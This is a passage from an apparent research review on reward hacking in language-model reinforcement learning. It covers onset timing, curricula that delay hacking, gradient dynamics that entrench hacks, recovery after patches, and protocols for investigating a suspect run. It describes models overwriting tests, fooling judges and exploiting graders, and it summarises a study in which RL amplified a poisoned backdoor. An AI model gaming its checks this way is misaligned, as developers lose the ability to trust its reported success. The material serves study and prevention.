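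After a hack has taken over, an investigator can measure each hack's exposure from the saved starting checkpoint and the grader. If the hack that took over had by far the highest exposure, the recipe favoured it. If several others had higher exposure, this run's sampling probably played a larger part. The calculation only covers hacks that someone has thought to look for, and Lyu and colleagues tested it on known patterns in one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

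### Rollouts, prompt order and difficulty

Hacking tends to start earlier when each prompt gets more rollouts. Deng and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt, and suggest that more rollouts give the model more chances to discover a rare hack. If a hack occurs once in a thousand attempts, a step with 16 prompts and 16 rollouts each has a 23 percent chance of containing at least one hack. With 64 rollouts each, the chance is 64 percent. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts also makes each batch four times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discovery.

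Prompt order also matters. In SimHack's runs, hacking began earlier when training moved from easy problems to harder ones, as it often does, than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where there are few correct rollouts to compete with hacks.

They then used the simulator to choose four curricula designed to delay hacking, and tested them in real runs. On average, onset came 96.6 percent later than with four ordinary orderings (random, easy problems first, hack-prone problems first and hack-prone problems last). Before onset, the share of correct solutions without hacking was also 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. Since the problems were the same, changing their order was enough to nearly double the training time before onset. A developer could stop training at onset and keep the checkpoint from just before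 it.

Lyu and colleagues found an even stronger effect of difficulty. They paired runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the starting model. In seven of the 12 pairs, exploitation took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. GRPO's scaling offers an explanation. In a group of eight rollouts of which the judge accepts a share q, an accepted answer receives an advantage of

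$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of early answers to hard problems, which gives an accepted hack an advantage of nearly 1.9. They accepted almost two thirds of answers to easy problems, where the advantage is only about 0.7. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may explain part of the gap.

Easier problems do not help prevent hacking in every environment. In Prime Intellect's exercise texts, the secret word "silver" took over after 47 steps when only the easiest instruction counted, compared with 77 steps with seven instructions of mixed difficulty. The model already followed the easiest instruction every time, so only the secret word could raise its score further. In the programming environments, by contrast, a correct solution already earns the full reward, so a model that can solve the problem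 gains nothing by adding a hack.

### Delay or a different end state

Delaying hacking would have limited value if every run eventually hacked. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* provides the best evidence on this point. It compares three equal-sized sets of programming problems, of which the untrained model solved 20, 38 and 49 percent. Without monitoring, all ten runs on the hardest set hacked, compared with six of ten on the easiest. The runs that hacked on the easiest set began about 70 steps later on average.

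All of these runs lasted 400 steps, so the four clean ones might just have needed longer to start hacking. The researchers continued every run on the easiest set to 800 steps, and hacking rates and performance hardly changed, either on average or for individual random seeds. This suggests that the hacking and clean runs had settled into different end states under the same reward.

That is a clear sign of path dependence, but it comes from few runs. If the set of problems made no difference, all four clean runs would still fall in the easy group about 4 percent of the time. The researchers did not extend the runs on the medium or hard sets, and a hack that takes several thousand steps to develop would not appear within 800. In SimHack, nobody has tested whether the best curricula prevent hacking or only delay it.

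### Goals left over from earlier tasks

Developers often train a model on several tasks in succession, and what it learned from one may affect what it learns from the next. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this with small agents in mazes. An agent earned reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first.

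Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on red crosses. Early goals could also block later ones. After training on red diamonds, an agent could succeed with red crosses by continuing to pursue anything red. This strengthened its preference for red, and it valued the cross shape much less than an agent that had started with red crosses. Reversing the order of two goals could change the final preferences a great deal when the goals shared a colour or shape, but the researchers saw no strong effect of order when they shared neither.

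Something similar could happen with a reward hack. If a model learns on its first tasks to look for the test file, and this also earns reward on later ones, training may put little pressure on it to learn what is new about them. This is a conjecture, because these agents were not hacking and the mazes are far simpler than a language model's tasks. Each agent also had only one random seed, although the many combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for that.

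The order of training had a modest effect overall. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Its average error on their measure was 0.151, and a version that ignored the order of the tasks did almost as well, at 0.153. A version that used only the last task did much worse, at 0.204, so knowing all the tasks mattered more than knowing their order. An earlier preference could also persist easily. While an agent was learning to reach red crosses, its mazes contained no blue diamonds, so it lost no reward by keeping its preference for them.

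### Models that are slow to hack

Some models hardly learn to hack even under conditions that seem to invite it. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and each problem included a hint from which a model could work out the exploit. The group trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and varied the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Part of the slow rise in apparent hacking came from graders that passed honest programs with bugs.

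The group then fine-tuned several models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B were about equally able to hack, each succeeding about 35 percent of the time when told to look for exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still hacked about 25 percent of the time, but Qwen3-32B did so less than 5 percent of the time.

Qwen3-4B, however, hacked in all ten runs on the hard programming problems described above, so the Qwen3 family is not safe in general. Much of the difference may come from how difficult the exploits are. Overwriting a test function takes a few lines, while some of EleutherAI's exploits require working out how a particular grader fails.

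A later EleutherAI model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, supports this explanation. In August 2026 the group trained Qwen3-8B further on tens of thousands of documents about reward hacking, including nearly 3,000 about these particular exploits. When prompted to hack, the new model still had an exploit rate of only 2.1 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for the original. Nearly all of its exploits were of the same three kinds that the original model used most. GRPO led to near-total hacking within tens of steps when many of the training problems allowed those three kinds of exploit, but not when few did. A model that doesn't learn to hack in one environment may therefore have lacked opportunities for the exploits it already tends to produce.

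### When one hack replaces another

Onset studies show when a hack first appears, but not whether it would disappear if it stopped earning reward, because the loophole usually stays open until the run ends. In SimHack and in the extended runs on easy problems, a model that kept hacking was still earning reward for it.

Lyu and colleagues did see some hacks replaced by other hacks. In the run where "{" took hold first, "Thought process:" took hold ten steps later and had replaced it by step 300. The same happened with other pairs, and the later hack always fooled the judge more often than the one it replaced. A hack first spreads by scoring better than the model's ordinary answers. Once it fills most of a group, another pattern can displace it only if that pattern has a still higher chance of reward and the model still samples it. In another run, the model had already stopped producing the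 pattern with the higher chance of reward, and the first hack persisted.

An early hack therefore does not always persist. The later behaviors that replaced it had a higher success rate, though, whereas an honest solution to a hard problem often has a lower one. The experiments do not show whether a model would return to honest work if honest work and the hack earned equal reward, or if the hack stopped earning reward.

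### A protocol for a suspect run

The first test is to repeat the run from the same starting checkpoint, with the prompt order fixed and several new random seeds. One clean repeat proves little, because a recipe that leads to hacking 60 percent of the time will still produce a clean run 40 percent of the time. That recipe would produce five clean repeats only 1 percent of the time, but five clean repeats are still compatible with a true hacking rate as high as 45 percent. For each run, the investigator should record whether hacking took over and at which step. If it takes over in every run at about the same step, the recipe makes hacking likely. If it takes over in only some runs, chance played a large part in the original outcome, though a recipe that leads to hacking in half its runs still needs changing.

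Early rollouts are worth logging in full, because the evidence of how a hack began is gone once the hack dominates. A useful log records the prompt, its place in the training order, the full answer, the reward, the advantage and any tampering with the tests, including failed attempts and cases where the program was correct anyway. An investigator can then find the first rewarded hack and check whether later ones appeared on similar problems.

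Searching the model's reasoning for signs of intent will miss many of the first hacks. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on exploits and examined checkpoints during training. At an early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits came with no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning, compared with only 32 of 192 at a later one. The first exploits looked accidental, and deliberate ones came later. Reinforcement learning may behave differently, but it is safer to detect hacks from what the code does.

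The investigator should also sample the starting model to measure the exposure of each known flaw. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers per checkpoint, which was enough to find every pattern that could win in their runs. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 answers could still occur up to about 7 times in 10,000, so the model could have found it by chance.

The last test is to reorder the prompts while keeping the same set and the same number of steps. One order could move the problems that produced the first rewarded hacks to the end, and another could spread the hard problems evenly through the run. Each order needs several random seeds, because even runs with identical orders differ widely. If hacking starts later when the suspect problems come later, they probably started the spread, and the developer can repair or remove them. If hacking starts at about the same time in every order,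 the cause is more likely to be the starting model, the grader or the problems as a whole. The developer should run any order that seems to prevent hacking for at least twice as long, as with the runs on easy problems, to check that the order has not merely delayed it.

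## Checking what the reward still pays, and how updates respond

If a hack still receives more reward than honest attempts, that is enough to explain why it persists, so investigators should start by measuring the reward for each. But an update depends on how common a behaviour is as well as on its reward, so a common hack can become more likely relative to an honest solution even when the honest solution receives equal or higher reward.

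### Measuring what each behaviour earns

The investigator makes this measurement by sampling several hundred rollouts from the current checkpoint on training prompts, sorting them into hacks, honest attempts and everything else, and averaging the reward in each group. Honest attempts that fail belong in the honest average. The reward should include every term used in training, such as format bonuses, length penalties and any KL penalty. A one-line edit to a test is shorter than a real program, so a length penalty alone could give hacks a higher average reward than honest attempts.

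The comparison also has to use the same prompts for both behaviours. Suppose a model hacks on hard problems and works honestly on easy ones. Its honest attempts might succeed 95 percent of the time, but they would succeed only 30 percent of the time on the problems where it hacks. An average over all prompts would hide the large advantage of hacking on the hard problems.

The sampling settings should match those used in training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that always choosing the most probable token seemed to exaggerate small imbalances between a model's behaviours.

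### From rewards to updates

The simplest useful model of training has one prompt and a short list of possible actions, such as hacking, solving the task honestly and failing. The policy keeps a score $z_i$ for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad J = \sum_j p_j r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the average reward for action $j$, and $J$ is the average reward of the whole policy. Raising one score raises that action's probability and lowers all the others. In symbols, $\partial p_j/\partial z_i$ equals $p_i(1-p_i)$ when $j$ is the same action as $i$, and $-p_i p_j$ otherwise. Adding up the effects on $J$ gives

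$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i r_i - p_i\sum_j p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

Gradient ascent changes each action's score in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage. The probability appears because an action that makes up 30 percent of rollouts contributes 30 percent of the terms in the update.

The times below are in units of one divided by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit is 100 steps.

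### When the hack earns the same as an honest solution

Suppose a hack and an honest solution both earn the best available reward, $r$, and the hack starts out more common. Their advantages are equal, so the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_{\text{hack}}}{p_{\text{honest}}} = (p_{\text{hack}} - p_{\text{honest}})(r - J)$$

Both factors are positive as long as the policy still sometimes does something worse. The hack's lead over the honest solution therefore grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger. The research group Geodesic calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic and gives a short proof along these lines. This dynamic explains how a preference for the hack can grow even though the hack and the honest solution get the same score.

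Barzdukas and colleagues had proved the same result another way. They replace each score with $v_i = e^{-z_i}$, which falls as the action becomes more favoured. If $Z$ is the sum of all the $e^{z_j}$, then $v_i$ changes at the rate $-(r_i - J)/Z$. This rate is the same for two actions with equal reward, so the difference between their $v$ values, $c$, never changes. The ratio of hacks to honest solutions is then

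$$\frac{p_{\text{hack}}}{p_{\text{honest}}} = \frac{v_{\text{honest}}}{v_{\text{hack}}} = 1 + \frac{c}{v_{\text{hack}}}$$

and it rises throughout because $v_{\text{hack}}$ keeps falling.

They leave open whether the less common solution eventually disappears, but in this simple model it does. The quantities $p_i(r_i - J)$ sum to zero over all actions, so the sum of the scores stays constant, and so does the product of all the $v$ values. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that $v$ grows without limit for every action that earns less than the best reward. Since the product is constant and $v_{\text{honest}}$ stays above $c$, $v_{\text{hack}}$ must shrink to zero, so the ratio grows without limit.

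The same two facts give the whole course of a run. In this example, hacks and honest solutions earn 1 and failures earn 0:

| Failures | Hacks | Honest solutions | Hacks per honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| 30% | 56.6% | 13.4% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 79.1% | 10.9% | 7.2 |
| 1% | 94.6% | 4.4% | 22 |
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 1.5% | 66 |

Honest solutions more than double at first because honest solving and the hack are both replacing failures. They decline later as the hack takes over. A developer who checked the true reward only early in this run would see it improving.

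The total share of honest work can also be misleading. For example, a hack that is always the same line of code might make up 10 percent of rollouts, while ten different correct programs make up 2 percent each. Honest work is twice as common in total, but the hack is five times as common as any single correct program. If the policy kept a separate score for each, the hack would become more common relative to every correct program and eventually dominate. A real network does not keep them separate, so rewarding one correct program may also make the others more likely.

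One experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues comes close to testing the equal-reward case in a language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on multiple-choice questions that each carried a year. The examples came from three artificial policies, each of which answered questions up to its cutoff year and refused later ones. The 2024 policy supplied 80 percent of the examples, the 2025 policy 15 percent and the 2026 policy 5 percent. The team then ran reinforcement learning on questions marked 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 policies answer equally well. The 2025 policy's share rose to 81 percent. If the two had kept their three-to-one ratio, it could have reached at most 75 percent.

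The difference is small, and the model may not have matched the 15 and 5 percent shares exactly before reinforcement learning. Each answer also named its policy at the start, which made the choice unusually similar to picking from a short list. Still, the difference is in the direction the equation predicts.

The argument applies to anything the reward ignores, including the reasons behind an action. Geodesic simulated a policy with one ineffective way of thinking and two effective ones, one aligned and one misaligned. The two effective ones performed identically in training but differently elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures had indistinguishable training curves, but only the run that started with more of the aligned thinking behaved well outside training. A model that has returned to honest answers may likewise have kept the reasoning that once led it to hack.

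### When the hack earns less

If hacking starts out common enough relative to honest solutions, it can stay more common for a long time even when its reward is lower. Suppose a policy hacks on 30 percent of its attempts, solves the task honestly on 2 percent and fails on 68 percent. If the reward is 0.8 for a hack, 1 for an honest solution and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.26.

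| Action | Probability | Advantage | Change in score per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.162 |
| Honest solution | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.0148 |
| Failure | 0.68 | −0.26 | −0.1768 |

The honest solution has the larger advantage, but the hack's score rises eleven times as fast. Under these equations, hacks make up more than 90 percent of attempts within 15 units of time. The honest share rises slightly, falls to about 0.4 percent, and then recovers, matching the hack's share only after about 1,400 units.

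Recovery is certain in this model because the hack's advantage turns negative once the average reward rises above 0.8. It is slow because an update to the honest solution is proportional to how often the model produces it. When failures have gone and only two actions remain, the time has an exact formula. Let $e$ be the share of honest solutions and $d$ the amount by which their reward exceeds the hack's. Their share grows at the rate

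$$\frac{de}{dt} = 2d\,e^2(1-e)^2$$

Integrating until $e$ reaches one half gives

$$t = \frac{1}{2d}\left[\frac{1}{e} - \frac{1}{1-e} + 2\ln\frac{1-e}{e}\right] \approx \frac{1}{2de}$$

where $e$ now means the share at the start and the approximation holds when it is small. For $d = 0.2$ and $e = 0.001$, the approximation gives 2,500 units.

The formula also applies when a developer closes the loophole. If the hack now gets a reward of 0 and an honest solution gets 1, $d$ rises to 1. Recovery then takes about 500 units if honest solutions start at a 0.1 percent share, and about 12 if they start at 5 percent. The amount of honest behaviour that remains can therefore affect recovery time more than how far the hack's reward falls.

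A second round of training in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment shows this kind of recovery in a language model. This round used questions marked 2026, which the 2025 policy refuses. The 2026 policy had at most 19 percent of the probability at that point, but it rose to 96 percent. Because the model could still produce the alternative, training replaced the 2025 policy once it stopped earning reward, even though it had dominated for a whole stage of training.

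*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved more generally that gradient ascent on an expected reward under softmax is necessarily sensitive to the starting scores, and called the regions that slow it down "gravity wells". Convergence can be much slower in tasks with a sequence of decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructed tasks for which the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even with exact gradients and a starting policy that favours no action. These are deliberately hard worst cases, so they do not predict how long a coding agent would take to abandon a hack.

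### How the update rule changes the result

The equal-reward result depends on the update rule. Natural gradient ascent, a variant that corrects for how strongly each score affects the probabilities, removes the extra factor of $p_i$. As Barzdukas and colleagues note, the probabilities then follow the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i(r_i - J)$$

Under this rule, the ratio of two behaviours changes only if their rewards differ, so a hack that starts twice as common as an equally rewarded honest solution stays twice as common.

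Escape from a worse hack is also much faster under the natural gradient. With two actions, the honest solution reaches half after $\ln((1-e)/e)/d$ units of time, or about 35 units in the example that took 2,500 under ordinary gradient ascent. A unit may not mean the same amount of computation under both rules, so it is more informative to compare how the times grow. Cutting the initial honest share tenfold multiplies the time by about ten under ordinary gradient ascent, but adds only about 12 units under the natural gradient.

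GRPO's division by the standard deviation affects the outcome less. With one prompt and very large groups, it multiplies every score's update by the same number. This changes how fast the policy moves but not its path, so the shares in the equal-reward table would stay the same. The division can shorten a slow escape considerably because it enlarges small differences in reward.

Language models usually train with optimizers that rescale updates in another way, and all their outputs share the same weights, so it isn't clear which of the idealized rules they resemble more. Geodesic lists the effect of other ways of representing the policy as an open question. The natural-gradient case is a reason not to assume that an equally rewarded hack will inevitably take over.

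### When the hack earns more

If a hack always works and honest attempts succeed 80 percent of the time, exact gradients favour the hack in the long run, as long as the policy starts with some probability of hacking. In Geodesic's simulation of this case, the policy went straight to hacking when hacks and honest attempts began equally common. When hacks began much rarer, it first learned to do the task honestly. Once most attempts were honest, only hacking could raise the reward further, and with more updates the policy turned towards it.

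The two-action formula gives the length of the delay if the hack's starting share replaces the honest one. At a reward gap of 0.2, a hack that starts at 0.1 percent takes about 2,500 units to reach half of the attempts, and one that starts at 0.01 percent takes about 25,000. Cleaning the fine-tuning data therefore delays the hack in proportion to how rare it makes the hack.

That time may be enough, because real training runs end. Limited sampling can also protect a model that almost never hacks, because an update cannot reinforce a hack that never occurs. If a hack has a probability of one in a million per attempt, a run of 1,000 steps with 256 rollouts each has a 77 percent chance of never producing it. This protection weakens as the run gets longer, and a developer who relies on it needs to know that the hack is that rare.

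In one security experiment, reinforcement learning made a rare but well-rewarded behaviour much more common. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on poisoned examples that taught them to call an outside tool under an attacker's control. The tool could return correct answers, so calling it earned more reward than the models' own attempts. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 0 to 0.2 percent of inputs. Zhang then ran reinforcement learning without altering its data, reward or training procedure, and the attack succeeded on 40 to 98 percent of inputs like those in training and on 13 to 30 percent of held-out ones.

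### How sampling can commit a run

Real training replaces the exact gradient with an estimate from a few rollouts. In an RLOO group, the change in an action's score is proportional to

$$f_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $f_i$ is the share of the group's rollouts that took the action and $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. An action that is missing from the group gets no direct update, whatever its probability or reward.

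If a hack and an honest solution start equally likely and earn the same reward, early luck can determine which one training favours. Suppose the first successful rollout is a hack. The update makes hacking more likely, so the next success is more likely to be a hack too. If each success doubled the odds in favour of its own kind, there would be a 42 percent chance that every later success matched the first. If each success raised the odds by only 10 percent, that chance would be about 1 in 4,000. The calculation ignores the way updates shrink as success becomes common, but it shows why early luck matters more when updates are large.

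This happened in Geodesic's simulations, where runs that started with two equally good actions at equal probability ended with very different mixtures of the two. The mixtures varied less with larger groups and a lower learning rate, which bring the updates closer to the exact gradient. In the example where hacking gets more reward, some starting points that led to honest work under exact gradients led to hacking in some sampled runs, because the policy happened to sample the hack early.

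The baseline, the average that an update subtracts from the reward, also affects how easily a policy commits to an action. If the baseline is lower than the reward for a sampled action, the update reinforces that action even when a better one exists. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2021) called this committal behaviour in *Beyond Variance Reduction*. They found a three-action problem where stochastic natural gradient updates could settle permanently on a worse action, even with the baseline that minimized the noise in the updates. A different, noisier baseline led to the best action with certainty. So the natural gradient, which escapes a bad start quickly when gradients are exact, can be riskier when they are estimated from samples.

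Group averages can cause the same problem early in training. If one attempt in a group hacks the reward and the rest fail, the hack gets a large positive advantage even if an honest solution would have earned more, because the group contains no honest solution to compare it with.

SimHack's repeated runs showed that onset varies with sampling in language models. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) provides a looser illustration. Qwen3.5-2B set the rewards for its own answers during 600 steps of GRPO. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they ended differently. Some made human-like claims about feelings, and one habitually declared that its answer deserved full marks. Because the model set the rewards, each change in its behaviour could also change what earned reward, which probably made the runs diverge more than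 they would have with a fixed grader.

### What shared weights and many tasks add

In the simple model, an update to one action affects the others only because the probabilities must sum to one. A language model uses the same weights for every token of every answer, so rewarding one rollout can directly make another more or less likely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an update that includes this effect. In outline, and leaving out noise, it is

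$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta\, p_i \sum_j p_j K_{ij} A_j$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_j$ is the effective advantage of rollout $j$, and $K_{ij}$ measures how strongly an update on rollout $j$ changes the probability of rollout $i$. The two rollouts can answer different prompts.

Rewarding a rollout that solves a problem correctly and also rewrites its test may reinforce both behaviors. Hacking can also spread from one prompt to others, as in SimHack. But rewards for similar honest solutions on other prompts can reinforce an honest solution too, in which case its rarity on one prompt matters less than in the simple model.

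Training on many tasks can also favour a general hack. If overwriting a test works on every programming problem, every problem can reinforce it, while an honest solution may depend on knowledge that helps with only a few other problems. The hack could then grow faster even if both behaviours received the same reward on each prompt. The difference in growth depends on how widely each behaviour transfers, which Geodesic's model cannot show because it has only one task.

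Skills can also compete, and Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) described one form of this in *Ray Interference*. An agent that is good at one part of its task collects more useful experience of that part and so improves at it faster. If improving one part harms another through shared weights, the agent tends to learn the parts one at a time, with long plateaus in between. A plateau in honest performance during a hacking run may therefore mean that learning the hack is holding back other skills, not that the model has reached its limit.

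Another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows how strong the effect across tasks can be. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to imitate two policies, Alice and Bob, in equal parts. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. Only the labels differed; the questions were identical. Reinforcement learning on A questions raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 percent and reduced accuracy on B questions from 40 percent to zero. This stage of training included no B questions, so it never penalized correct answers to them. Instead, the update made the model more likely to follow Alice's policy on all questions, which meant refusing the B questions.

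So the reward on one set of prompts may not explain a hack found there. The model may have learned the hack as part of a broader behavior that earns reward on other prompts.

### Tracking a hack as a trait

Because a toy model leaves out so much, it helps to measure how an update affected a hack in a real network. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) adapt the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait, such as tail length, changes from one generation to the next.

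For a language model, let $s$ be 1 if a rollout shows the trait and 0 if it does not, and let $T$ be the average of $s$. Let $\omega$ be a rollout's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Provided the update does not introduce rollouts that were previously impossible, the new average of $s$ equals the old average of $\omega s$, and the old average of $\omega$ is 1. Subtracting gives

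$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

In the equation, a trait becomes more common if the update tends to favour rollouts that have it. This can happen even if the trait didn't cause the reward, because it can "hitchhike" on another property that did. If the trait is a measurement inside the network, its meaning can drift during training, so the equation needs a second term for that drift.

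Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with multiple-choice arithmetic. Prompts suggested an answer, but only correct answers earned reward. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run, and another set of runs had no suggestions. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions, and changed each suggestion to see whether the model's answer followed it.

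Models from runs where the suggestion had been right at least half of the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. In the other runs, changing the suggestion had almost no effect by the end. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a guess, so following it gave this small model no extra reward. At 50 percent, copying the suggestion gave twice as much reward as guessing, even though suggestions were not an explicit part of the reward.

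In every set of runs, the change the team calculated from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change. They also tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 steps of training on mathematics problems. To keep the measurements stable, they updated only the layers above the one they were measuring. The calculated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Features associated with high reward at the start generally became more active, but they levelled off after about three to five steps while the model's accuracy kept rising.

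The Price equation is true by definition, so the close agreement shows that researchers can estimate its terms accurately from samples, not that the equation can predict a run. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a method of accounting rather than forecasting. To predict the next hundred steps, a developer would also need a model, such as the softmax equations or SimHack, of how the covariance will change.

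Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more common. Apollo developed it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and tested it in several reinforcement learning setups. The framework is meant to let developers intervene on the cause of a misaligned trait. For a reward hack, this would mean separating the reward that hacks earn directly from other pressures that make them more common.

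An investigator can roughly make this separation with two neighbouring checkpoints. They first sample rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, label the hacks, and compute each rollout's probability under both checkpoints. If 10 percent of the rollouts are hacks and the update multiplied their probability by 1.2 on average, the equation gives a rise of 2 percentage points. They then compare the rewards of hacks and honest attempts on each prompt.

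If hacks get more reward than honest attempts on the same prompts, the reward is the likely reason hacking is increasing. If both get the same reward but hacks are more common, the rich-get-richer effect is a good candidate. If hacks get less reward on these prompts and still increase, the investigator should also check how common they are and whether other prompts in the batch reward similar behaviour. Long coding rollouts will probably need many more samples than Soubki and colleagues' short answers, because small changes in the probability of each token multiply over thousands of tokens.

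## Checking whether the model still tries the honest solution

If a model has almost stopped trying honest solutions, correcting the reward may change nothing, because on-policy training can only reinforce what the model samples. Rare honest solutions recover slowly even with exact gradients, and with only a few sampled rollouts per prompt, they may not start to recover before the run ends. The investigator therefore needs to know how often the model still attempts the task honestly and how often those attempts succeed.

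### Groups that teach nothing

The model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same score. A dominant hack can produce such groups both while the loophole is open, when all eight rollouts hack and pass, and after a developer closes it, when all eight hack and fail. Training does not penalize the hack for these failures, because no rollout in the group scored higher.

Before the patch, training can make the few remaining honest attempts even rarer. If seven hacks pass and one honest attempt fails, GRPO gives the honest attempt an advantage of about −2.6 and each hack about 0.38. If the honest attempt also passes, every advantage is zero, so a successful honest attempt is reinforced only when a hack in the same group fails.

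Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the exact share of groups without a signal. If each of $g$ independent rollouts passes with probability $p$, that share is

$$(1-p)^g + p^g$$

After a patch that stops every hack, $p$ is the share of attempts that are honest multiplied by the success rate of honest attempts. The table assumes groups of 8 attempts, honest attempts that succeed half the time, and 32 groups per training step.

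| Honest share of attempts | Groups with a signal | Number of such groups per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 10.8 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.13 |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.013 |

At an honest share of 0.1 percent, the run produces one useful group about every eight steps, but at 0.01 percent it takes nearly 80 steps to produce one.

When an honest success does occur, it has a large effect on training. If the other seven attempts in its group are failed hacks, it gets an advantage of about 2.6, so a single update makes the honest solution more likely and the hack less likely. Recovery can therefore be quick once it has started. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) saw this in *POPE* when they trained a model on a single hard mathematics problem. The model often earned no reward until it solved the problem once by luck, and then it learned quickly.

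Other reward terms can give a signal even when every rollout fails the tests, but that signal isn't always helpful. Deng and colleagues gave half a point for code that compiles, so the scores in a group of failed hacks still differ if one of them doesn't compile. Because GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group, this half-point difference produces advantages as large as passing the tests would. The model would then learn to write hacks that compile.

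Some methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), use a learned prediction of the reward as their baseline. Just after a patch, that prediction should still be high from the period when hacks passed, so failed hacks get negative advantages until the prediction falls. This pushes the model away from the hack but not toward any particular alternative.

### Measuring what remains

Several hundred rollouts are enough to compare rewards but may be too few to find a rare honest attempt. If 0.1 percent of rollouts are honest, the investigator needs about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The investigator should sample them at the training temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, because always choosing the most probable token can hide much of the remaining honest behavior, as it did in the model that Khalifa and colleagues seeded with hacks. Rollouts that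 are not hacks may still be failures, so they need labels too.

A model that seems to hack every time can still produce a few correct answers for further training to reinforce. After GRPO, the two models in the digit-coding experiment by Moya and colleagues still answered correctly 2.2 and 0.5 percent of the time. If someone had then corrected the verifier, and the training prompts resembled the test prompts, about 16 and 4 percent of groups of eight answers would have contained at least one correct answer.

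Honest attempts need to be counted separately from successes, because the same success rate can have different causes. A model that solves problems honestly in 0.5 percent of runs may be trying every time and finding the problems too hard, or it may be trying in only 1 percent of runs and succeeding in half of those. Easier problems would help the first model much more than the second, which would improve mainly by trying more often. To estimate how much ability is left, researchers can instruct the model to solve the problem without touching the tests, or give it the beginning of a correct solution, and see whether it succeeds more often.

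Something other than the model may also cause every attempt in a group to fail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes judges that examine such groups in a coding environment and decide whether the cause is real difficulty, unclear requirements, a broken environment or a grading failure. This check is especially useful after a patch, because a patch that wrongly rejects correct programs produces the same zero scores as a model that never tries the honest solution. Many training systems discard groups with identical scores, so the groups have to be counted before that filter runs.

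### How many successes it takes

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* measures most directly how often a rare behaviour must succeed before training makes it common. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) wrote 9 million short text games and trained small language models on them from scratch, so they knew exactly what each model had learned before reinforcement learning.

In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the way and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally works four times in five. In some games the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. A failed key produces the same message in both cases, so the player has to infer which it is. If a share $v$ of locks have changed, the probability that this one has, after $k$ failures of the key, is

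$$\pi(k) = \frac{v}{v + (1-v)\,0.2^k}$$

With $v$ at 5 percent, the probability is 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. If there is time for only one more try, the hammer is the better choice once the probability exceeds about 44 percent, which happens after the second failure.

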